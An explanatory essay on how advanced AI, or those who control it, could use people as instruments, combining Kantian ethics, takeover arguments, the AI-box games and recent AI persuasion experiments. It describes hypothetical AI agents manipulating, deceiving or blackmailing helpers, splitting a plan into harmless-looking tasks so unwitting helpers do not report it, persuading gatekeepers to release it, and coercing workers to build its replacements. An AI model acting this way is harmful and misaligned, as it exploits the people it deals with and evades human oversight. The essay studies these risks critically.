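# Using people as instruments: how advanced AI, or the few who control it, could direct human behaviour and thought

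## What it means to use a person as an instrument

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software and cannot open a door or sign for a delivery by itself, but it can write to people who can. Many AI systems now work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, web browsers and payment accounts. An agent that lacks hands, legal standing or a key to the building can get a person who has them to act on its behalf. Whoever controls such a system can also use it on a great many people at once to change what they do or, more slowly, what they believe and want.

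A person becomes an instrument when her actions serve someone else's goal in a way that bypasses her own informed judgement or consent. The definition is narrow because people constantly serve one another's purposes, usually without harm. The operator is the person or small group, such as a developer, company or government, that decides how an AI system is built, instructed or used.

### One parcel, five methods

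Suppose an agent needs a parcel moved from a pickup locker, and someone has to type in the code. The agent has found Dana, who lives two streets from the locker and runs errands for cash, and it has her email address.

It could make the case to her in a message saying that it is an AI system writing on behalf of a Mr Okafor, that the box holds his medicine, that he cannot leave his flat and that the locker closes at six. Dana can ring Mr Okafor to check, and she can refuse. This is rational persuasion, which means changing someone's belief or behaviour with reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add, in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, that the persuader's goal has to be transparent. Even a message in which every sentence is true fails this condition if someone assembled it for a purpose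 that Dana cannot see.

Or the agent could offer Dana twenty pounds. The money gives her a new reason to run the errand, which she can weigh against the bus fare and the rain. If she knows what the errand is and whom it serves, the agent has not bypassed her judgement.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The agent might spend three weeks writing to Dana warmly and attentively, wait for an evening when she writes that she feels useless, and then mention that a real friend would fetch the box. It could do this without lying. Akbulut and colleagues list two ways to manipulate someone: exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, and misrepresenting information. The second can become deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, which they treat as a special case of manipulation. For example, the agent might tell Dana that the box holds medicine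 when it holds stolen passports.

The last method is coercion, which gets someone to act by threats or by removing their acceptable alternatives. The agent has found messages that Dana would hate her employer to read, and it threatens to forward them unless she goes to the locker. Dana may understand her situation perfectly. Unlike manipulation, which damages her ability to choose among her options, coercion damages the options themselves.

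A common way to tell coercion from hard bargaining is to ask what would have happened had the two parties never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes coercion as a threat to make someone worse off than she would have been without the encounter. Blackmail fits this description. The entry also describes a rich man who offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave. This offer doesn't fit, because he has threatened nothing, and she understands the terms. Most people still think he wrongs her, and this wrong is usually called exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of another's need. Paying someone can therefore be wrong even without coercion, and it also becomes deception if the payer lies about the job.

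None of these definitions depends on how the errand turns out. If the agent plays on Dana's loneliness and the box really does hold medicine, Mr Okafor gets his pills and nobody suffers. Akbulut and colleagues would still count a "process harm", because the agent set out to subvert her deliberation. They distinguish this from "outcome harm", which depends on whether the manipulation worked and whether she lost anything by it. By contrast, they read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A law may need that threshold, but the idea of an instrument does not, because a person can be used as one in a good cause.

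### Kant and the plumber

The idea that there is something wrong with using people is best known from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant divides the world into things and persons. A thing has value as a means to what somebody wants. A person is a rational being who can set her own ends (goals), which makes her an "end in herself", someone whose standing does not depend on her usefulness. Kant concludes that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in anyone else, also as an end and never only as a means. This principle is now called the formula of humanity.

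Kant objected to using a person *only* as a means. A householder with a burst pipe uses the plumber to get it fixed, and the plumber uses the householder to earn the rent. Kant saw nothing wrong with this. *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (Kleingeld, 2020) takes Kant's own example from a student's transcript of his lectures, in which you use a mason to get a house and he uses you to get money. According to the same transcript, Kant said of a hired servant that "he must also will it". The plumber has heard what the job is, has named a price and could have refused. Fixing the pipe has become one of the plumber's own ends.

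Kant's own example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. The lender, Kant writes, "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him", and so cannot share the purpose of the action. Although the lender agreed, he agreed to a loan, and the borrower was taking money he never meant to repay.

### Two tests, and where they strain

Kant's remark about the lender is very short, and philosophers have drawn two different tests from it.

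One test is possible consent. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, you use a person merely as a means if she cannot consent to what you are doing, and she can consent only if she could stop you by refusing. Deception fails this test. Dana cannot refuse the passport errand because she has never heard of it. Threats fail too, though less clearly. In the encyclopedia's example, a mugger will take the wallet whatever the victim answers, whereas Dana could refuse the blackmailer and put up with the exposure. But she can no longer refuse and be left as she was before the message arrived.

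The hard case is a jogger who has collapsed in a park and is unconscious when a passer-by starts chest compressions. She cannot consent, so the rescuer seems to fail the test. One repair is to count only cases in which the user himself made consent impossible. That clears the rescuer, but it also clears a man who assaults a victim whom somebody else has drugged, and an agent that exploits a false belief planted by another party. Kleingeld has a better reply. Kant's German verb means "use", though two influential English translators rendered it as "treat", and the rescuer is helping the jogger, not using her for anything. This reply resolves the jogger case but is less helpful with another of the encyclopedia's cases, in which a doctor enrols an unconscious patient in a trial of an experimental treatment because nothing else is likely to save him. The doctor does use the patient without his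 agreement, yet it is hard to believe that she wrongs him.

The other test is whether the person could share the goal you are using her for. She could not if it would wreck something she is pursuing and would not give up. The lender wants his money back, so he cannot also will that it never be repaid. Dana wants to stay out of prison, so she cannot share a goal that would put her there. This test handles some harmless lies better than the test of possible consent does. If you mislead your sister-in-law to keep your wife's birthday party secret, she has no chance to refuse, but she would presumably support the party.

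The test of whether one person can share another's goal has trouble with competition. Suppose two tennis players each want to finish the year as number one. Each needs the other as an opponent, and neither can share the other's goal without giving up her own. Strictly applied, the test implies that each uses the other merely as a means, even if both play fairly and entered the tournament freely. Hardly anyone would accept that. The players' conduct seems acceptable because both agreed to compete, which makes consent relevant again.

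Kleingeld requires actual consent and puts the burden on the person who is using someone else. For her, you use someone merely as a means if you use her for your ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine consent to being used in that particular way. Consent is not genuine if it comes from deceit, misinformation, misunderstanding or manipulation. The person has to know what end she will serve, how she will serve it, and what that will demand of her.

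In Kleingeld's account, whether someone is used merely as a means depends on the user's principle, not just on whether the person consents. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who forces prisoners into dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner approves because he believes the results will save many lives. A test based only on consent would imply that the dictator uses every prisoner except him merely as a means. Kleingeld holds that he is no exception, because the dictator would have experimented on him without his agreement.

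Suppose the agent in the parcel example asks Dana politely, tells her the truth, and she says yes. On Kleingeld's account, it has still used her merely as a means if it would have turned to lies or blackmail had she said no, and she will never find out. Software may not be able to hold a moral principle, but we can apply the account without settling that by asking what the system does when someone refuses, and what its operator built or told it to do. An outsider could in principle check both, though a record of satisfied helpers would not show either.

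Fahmy's *Never Merely as a Means* (2023) gives consent a smaller role. It argues that only some of our duties to others depend on their consent, and that breaching either kind of duty can amount to using a person merely as a means. Kleingeld's account can condemn the enslavement of the mother who sells herself, because a slave master by definition does not make his use of her conditional on her continuing agreement. It is harder for a consent account to condemn a degrading job that the mother could quit at any time, but Fahmy's view leaves room to do so.

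Kleingeld also leaves open the practical question of how much the person has to know. Couriers carry sealed boxes every day, and nobody thinks they are being deceived. A workable test is whether the sender withheld something because it would have changed the person's answer. Dana doesn't need to know the brand of the medicine, but she does need to know about the passports. If she carries them unknowingly, she is an unwitting helper, a person who carries out part of a plan without knowing what the plan is.

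### The AI's goals or the operator's

Dana cannot tell who is behind the blackmail message, and her predicament is the same whoever it is. But who is behind it matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the message.

In one case, the AI system has a goal of its own that its developers and users never intended, which is what people in the field mean by a misaligned AI. It works through Dana because it has no body. In the other case, an operator is using Dana through a system that does exactly what it was told. The two cases need different remedies, and these can conflict. Training systems to follow instructions more reliably would reduce the first danger. By itself, it would do nothing to reduce the second and may well increase it, because rulers have always had to allow for subordinates who refuse orders, and an obedient machine would not refuse.

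Both dangers are older than the technology. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar at Oxford, described the second in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), a set of three lectures. He argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is in practice a power that some people hold over others, with nature as the tool. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. The owners of aeroplanes and radios can withhold them from other people, or use them to bomb those people or spread propaganda among them. Through contraception, the living decide who will be born. In the extreme case, Lewis imagined a generation with a complete science of heredity, upbringing and propaganda, whose planners, which he called Conditioners, could decide what sort of conscience all later people would have.

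Lewis thought the Conditioners would not be free either. Once they had stepped outside inherited morality to redesign it, they would have only their own impulses to guide them. That last step is open to doubt, since people who question a moral tradition usually keep much of it. The earlier part of his argument raises a problem for every test above, because a person whose wants someone else has designed will agree to what the designer asks and sincerely share the designer's ends. Kleingeld's rule that manipulated consent does not count gives the right result here, but only if someone can still tell that the manipulation took place.

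Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, considered both dangers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) protested against organisations in which all orders come from above and none go back up. His 1954 revision gives the fuller argument, in reply to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed an earlier book of Wiener's in *Le Monde*. Dubarle imagined a governing machine, a computer that would predict public opinion and markets so well that the state could outplay every citizen and leave each a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. He thought such predictions would hold steady only if the mass of people stayed ignorant while a skilled player exploited them, or if they willingly handed their decisions to a few.

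Wiener replied that the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take over by itself. He added that leaders might gain similar control without machines, if they governed by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as a machine's would be. In his view, people who serve in an organisation "as cogs and levers and rods" are parts of a machine, even though they are human.

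That ranking, with operators first and machines a distant second, rested on a judgement about the computers of 1954. Wiener wrote that the machine could not yet cope with the range of things people might do, and that this weakness "saves us so far". But elsewhere in the same chapter he warned that a machine that learns need not decide as we would, or in ways we could accept, and he compared it to the genie in the bottle. He also recalled Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines that cannot otherwise act conquer mankind by using men as their organs. He advised readers not to take Butler too seriously, because nobody in Butler's day understood how automata behave.

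## Why a capable AI would need people, and for how long

Samuel Butler's machines used men as their organs because they had none of their own. The modern argument that an AI system would work through people starts from the same lack, and it runs in five steps:

1. Some AI systems will have goals, in the sense that they choose actions because those actions bring some result closer.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with resources, such as money and information, and without interference.
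3. Software lacks hands, legal standing and other people's trust.
4. People have all three, and will sometimes lend them to whoever pays, persuades, deceives or threatens them.
5. An AI system with a goal therefore has a reason to work through people. If the system is misaligned, its goal may give it no reason to respect their judgement.

Only the second premise comes close to being true by definition. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a philosopher's reconstruction of the case for fearing that AI will seize power, uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, so the definition already implies that power is useful. Whether any system will seek power is an empirical question, and the other premises are empirical too. The third describes today's machines and law, and it could stop being true.

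Bales finds two reasons why a system that wanted to achieve things might seek control over people. It could use their labour, and it could stop them from switching it off or building a rival. He also argues that AI systems could gain power without people losing it, because "power" can mean the ability to do things as well as control over someone. Only control over someone necessarily leaves another person with less power. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich while her patients live longer.

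A system that needs labour might also do best by paying for it. Bales draws a comparison with nations, which sometimes go to war for what a neighbour produces but sometimes trade for it, because war harms even the winner. People attacked by an AI system would retaliate, probably with the help of other AI systems. So an AI that lacks hands has a reason to employ Dana, the errand-runner with the parcel, but not yet a reason to deceive or blackmail her.

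That reason comes from the job. Dana will fetch medicine for twenty pounds, so the agent loses nothing by being honest. A misaligned system has aims that its developers would probably try to correct if they learned of them. It could therefore seldom risk telling its helpers whom they were working for and why, and if it paid them without telling them, it would be deceiving them.

### Would it have goals at all?

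Many critics reject the first step, that an AI would have goals. Bales discusses the view that nothing has goals unless it "gives a damn", which would require a body and a place in a social world. He thinks this should shift our views but doubts that it is decisive, because a system may be goal-driven in a weaker sense and still cause trouble. For example, an agent could keep emailing couriers until a parcel arrives, whether or not it cares about anything.

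Bales puts more weight on the scope of a system's goals. A trading system's goal might be to advise on one share purchase within the next minute, or to make as much money as possible, for ever, by any means. Only the second goal gives it much reason to seek control of a civilisation. He considers it an open question whether systems will develop goals like that, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

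Others hope that a system clever enough to take over would also be wise enough not to want to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did most to spread the takeover argument, rejects this with his orthogonality thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of the argument, summarises the thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities "do not determine" a system's final goals. If the thesis is right, a highly capable system won't necessarily have good goals, but the thesis gives no reason to expect bad ones. To argue that bad goals are likely, Bostrom's side must also show that developers do not yet know how to instil good ones reliably.

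Doubts about what goals an AI would have weaken the argument that it would take over more than the argument that it would use people. Dana would be useful even to an AI with a narrow goal, and an operator can supply that goal. AI agents given modest tasks have already hired people and pressured them.

### The AI-box games

An early proposal for keeping a powerful AI safe was to confine it to a "box", meaning sealed hardware that could communicate only with its programmers, by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, thought the AI could persuade the programmers to let it out. People told him that the programmers could always just say no.

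In 2002 Yudkowsky began playing the AI. He and a "gatekeeper" typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and he paid the gatekeeper a small sum if the gatekeeper had not let him out of the box by the end. Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out. The encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment* quotes his later account of three more games, played after people had begun offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

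If the players reported honestly, three wins in five games show that words on a screen can lead someone to open the box even after resolving to keep it shut. The AI's part was played by a human, and a more capable system might do better. But five games against volunteers give no useful estimate of how often this would happen, and outsiders cannot find out why the gatekeepers gave way, because both sides agreed to reveal only the outcome.

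Yudkowsky defended the secrecy on the ground that anyone who read a transcript would announce that *they* wouldn't have fallen for it. But the secrecy has a serious drawback, because the published outcome doesn't show why a gatekeeper gave in. He may have heard a good argument and changed his mind, which is rational persuasion and not being used as an instrument. He may have been manipulated by an opponent who exploited an emotional weakness. Or he may have given in because he thought a surprising result would make the public take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

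The rules, most of which he wrote down after the second game, make the outcome even harder to interpret. Some handicap the AI player, who may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and who doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase. Others handicap the gatekeeper, who may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can declare that the week has passed, and if he tests a cure the AI has offered, the AI player decides whether it worked.

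*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost. A commenter pointed out that, faced with a real AI, they would sleep on the decision and then see what other smart people thought. Yudkowsky had suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers who could report their private conversations to one another, but he left it for others to run.

Later games had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported two wins and rewrote Yudkowsky's rules after finding them inadequate. One game ended in frustration, and its gatekeeper had found the whole exercise uninteresting.

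### How few helpers would be enough

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six abilities that he thought would matter to an AI trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation. An AI could use social manipulation to recruit supporters, persuade its guards to release it or win over governments. Bostrom's term "social manipulation" covers honest persuasion as well as manipulation in the strict sense.

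Bostrom's best-known illustration comes from Yudkowsky. An AI works out which strings of DNA would produce proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny, crude machine. It emails the strings to laboratories that make DNA to order, then finds one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive. The resulting machine builds a better one, and so on. Bostrom points out that finding a gullible stranger takes only human skill, and concludes that one person's help would probably be enough.

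The plan needs only one helper because it relies on science far more advanced than ours. Without the self-building machine, the AI would need factories, lorries, spare parts and many thousands of people to keep everything running. The weaker a system's technology, the more people it has to recruit, and the harder it becomes to keep the effort secret.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on the same kind of leap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, under *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, they argue that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, and that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be all it needed. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and mention a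 language model that, without trying, drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist.

Neither example gives the argument much support. A crime boss who goes to prison already has an organisation outside and a reputation for having people hurt. The crowd at the parade gave up an evening for something they expected to enjoy. Bostrom's mail-order laboratories are a better example because they already do physical work for strangers who write in and pay.

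The wider assumption that greater intelligence brings matching influence has drawn sharper criticism. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading group's guide, noted that Bostrom likens the gap between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse, and asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. The essay *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that a chess program far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. Likewise, it argues, an AI that could send you only 500 words would struggle to get you to kill your grandmother, however clever it was.

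The usual reply is that the AI can choose its target, so it only has to persuade somebody, not any particular person. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that the leading chatbots already reach close to a billion people, so a persuasive advantage well short of mind control might be enough. Experiments have begun to measure how large that advantage is. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues without assuming superhuman ability. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. That would worry most people, even though none of the attackers is a genius or has a body on Earth.

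The more people an AI contacts, the more likely it is to be reported, because people are unpredictable and talk to one another. In an invented example, an agent writes to 100,000 people. One in 10,000 does what it asks and one in 1,000 reports the message, so the agent gains ten helpers and sets off a hundred reports. A more persuasive agent would gain more helpers, but it might not be reported any less.

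An AI could get around this by using helpers who don't know what they are part of. Someone asked only to receive a parcel or rent a storage unit has nothing strange to report, and two such people would learn little by comparing notes. This works for short jobs that can be split into ordinary tasks. It works less well for a project that lasts for years, because the same helpers keep coming back and begin to wonder what the work is for.

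### How long people stay useful

The argument that an AI would need people because it lacks hands stops applying once the AI is capable enough. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which a system is strong enough to control people and still has reason to. Above the zone, a system has little reason to control people because it gains nothing from their labour and has nothing to fear from their anger. There may never be a system in the zone, because anything strong enough to control people might already be able to do without them.

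AI now depends on people almost completely. AI Impacts, a research group, observes that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because people run the power stations and make replacement parts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed watching for when this changes. In a January 2026 post, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, etch chips and repair power lines.

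Misaligned systems would have to reach that point to survive killing everyone, but not to take over. Cotra thinks AI systems might control the world while people still did key physical work, and might manipulate or coerce some of those people into building their own replacements.

Estimates of when AI could do without people differ by decades. Cotra and Lee debate the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty. Cotra believes that software limits robots more than hardware does, and that the software is improving fast. Lee thinks the human hand, with its dense sense of touch, is hard to match, and that robots must also be durable, since one whose elbow motor wears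 out every week isn't worth owning. He adds that much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running is in its workers' heads and isn't written down. Both forecasts are informed guesses, but Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would settle the question: how many humanoid robots companies build, how capable they are and how often they break.

The number of people still needed may matter more than the date when it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She asks Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do, while robots handle the rest. Lee accepts the scenario but thinks it would take far more than a thousand people. If a mine in Chile needs a human for the last 1% of the job, somebody has to be in Chile, and such jobs add up. He also hopes the workers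 wouldn't put up with it.

A system that relies on tens of millions of people has to keep an economy going, and a widespread refusal to work would cripple it. Cotra says that once it needs only hundreds or thousands, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. Most people would then have lost their bargaining power, although some would still be essential.

In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra follows the sequence to its last stage. Machines first become able to keep a sector running, though poorly, without people. Later, losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. Finally, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows the computer down.

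What happens to people after that also depends on the AI's goals. A system with modest aims might leave them alone. One pursuing ever more resources could harm them without controlling anybody, by taking the land and energy they live on. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that such an AI kills everyone. Bales agrees that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong given their assumptions about ability and ambition, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

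Robots would supply only one of the three things that software lacks, the ability to do physical work. An AI with robots still could not own a company or vouch for a stranger unless the law and other people allowed it. People could therefore remain useful as signatories and go-betweens after their labour was no longer needed, for as long as the decisions of banks and courts still mattered.

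## Changing people's minds in conversation

To use people, whether one courier or a thousand signatories, an AI has to get them to agree to things, and the easiest way to do that is to talk to them. For years the best-known evidence on how persuasive a machine might be was Yudkowsky's five secret games, in which a human played the machine. Since 2025 researchers have tested real systems on tens of thousands of people, and the systems have been more persuasive than skilled humans. People who accept these results still disagree about how much they matter outside an experiment.

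In most of the experiments, a volunteer rates a political statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with a persuader, and rates it again. A control group chats about something neutral or doesn't chat at all. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

The hardest test of AI persuasion so far set AI models against competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, supported by the UK government's AI Security Institute. They registered the plan for each experiment before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

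In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes, with either a human or a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, without being told which. The AI models were more persuasive than both the debaters and the canvassers. The debaters had competed at world-championship level. They chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised on the platform and could win bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and got the issues a week ahead.

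| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Elite debaters | World-championship competitors | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters, coached | Had also practised against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, but the AI moved them nearly twice as far. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader separately and found none with a larger effect than the AI's.

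A coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have said at key moments, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

Without restrictions, the models wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which put them level with the coached debaters.

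### Why many facts beat a few

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could look up. The unrestricted models made about 37 per conversation and the slowed-down ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group shifted people's views. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

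People's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Those who talked to a slowed-down model rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well they felt understood were lower by only about half as much. The many human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

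This is good evidence but not proof. Slowing a model down changes more than how many facts it gives, and a correlation across 13 groups can't rule out the effect of some other quality that accompanies the claims. The evidence also doesn't explain why claims persuade people. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents.

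A larger study by an overlapping team gives better evidence that the facts themselves matter. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's own moral values or to supply facts and evidence. Telling a model to supply information increased its persuasive effect by 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, and the next-best strategy increased it by 1.4. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this result doesn't depend on a correlation.

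The same study tested other explanations for what makes a model persuasive, including size and personalisation, which people often worry about. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Personalisation, in which the model tailors its case using details such as a person's age, politics and initial opinion, added 0.4 points on average, and no version of it added more than one point.

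Post-training, which is what developers do to a model after its main training, could matter more than either. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about three points in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a listener most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect by 2.3 points from a base of 7.3 for freely downloadable models. It added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

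A persuader therefore doesn't need the largest model or a file on every voter. According to the *Science* paper, many open models small enough to run on a laptop could in principle be trained this way.

The benefit of conversation itself is less certain. In the British study in *Science*, a chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the advantage with GPT-4.5 was 52%. But in two American studies, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly better than a generic one. Both teams found little benefit from tailoring, but they disagree on interaction. The British result is the safer guide because of the study's size, at least for long chats full of facts.

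### When the facts are wrong

In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims a persuader made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

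The *Science* study found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For example, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when instructed to fill the conversation with information, according to a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson that Investor.bg carried in Bulgarian. This trade-off may not be inevitable. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

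These findings make it harder to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* reports that the 2025 research attributed the chatbots' influence more to the accumulation of factual claims than to psychological manipulation. Listeners can't check claims that quickly, because 37 claims in 14 minutes is roughly one every 23 seconds, and the listener is also typing. They could check any single claim, as in rational persuasion, but they end up trusting the persuader for most of them.

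Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how the persuader chooses its claims. A model that quickly presents many true and relevant facts is doing what an expert short of time might do. But if its operator has found that false claims persuade just as well and tells it not to check its facts, the model is exploiting the listener's inability to check so many claims at once.

The AI's advantage may also be mostly limited to text. An AI can produce 294 words in a second, but saying them aloud at an ordinary pace would take about two minutes, and a human debater can talk much faster than she can type. Much of the difference in speed would disappear on the telephone or face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, and they point out that people might be more or less persuasive in person. They also tested only strangers, and a message from a friend or a doctor might still be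 more persuasive than one from an AI.

### Votes, money and what remains months later

Political scientists have usually thought that opinions about policy are easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

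In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters towards her by almost four points on a 100-point scale, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points. Asked how they would vote if the election were that day, about one in ten people in Canada and Poland had switched, and about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

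Rand said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that six minutes of chat had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. That comparison needs some care because advertisements have very little effect. Still, the *Nature* study's findings are consistent with those of the other studies. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about a candidate's character. In all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, which Rand thinks is probably due to their training material.

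An AI recruiting helpers has to get people to act, and changing their opinions doesn't always change their behaviour. Earlier research had found that conversations dense with information, which work best on attitudes, were less effective at prompting political action. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether conversation could persuade people to donate money. Canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £820,000 for Save the Children, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After about ten minutes of conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

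The canvassers raised giving by 6.6% of the bonus, or nearly seven pence a person, compared with a neutral conversation. The AI raised it by 21.3% of the bonus, more than three times as much. It persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave did so in larger amounts.

That shows that a short chat can change what someone does immediately afterwards. But the participants had only just received the money, the sum was tiny, and most people approve of the cause. The result is weak evidence about whether someone would give away a month's wages, or carry a box that might contain stolen passports.

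Most of the effect later faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The team also gave people from the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers on how much they gave.

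The follow-up was not part of the registered plan, and the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. But the decline fits earlier results. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the American part of the *Nature* study, about a third remained. Effects that last for months also suggest that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

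How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A government that hopes to change what a country believes needs the new opinions to last, or has to keep renewing them. An election campaign can wait until the week of the vote to persuade people. An agent that needs Dana to open a locker by six o'clock needs the effect to last only until the locker is open.

### The missing effects in the world

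If AI really out-persuades professionals, its influence ought by now to be visible somewhere. Several writers have looked for it and found little.

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts the experimental results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The researchers paid people to take part in the experiments, so they didn't have to compete for attention. A real campaign has to find voters who will stop what they are doing and argue with a chatbot.

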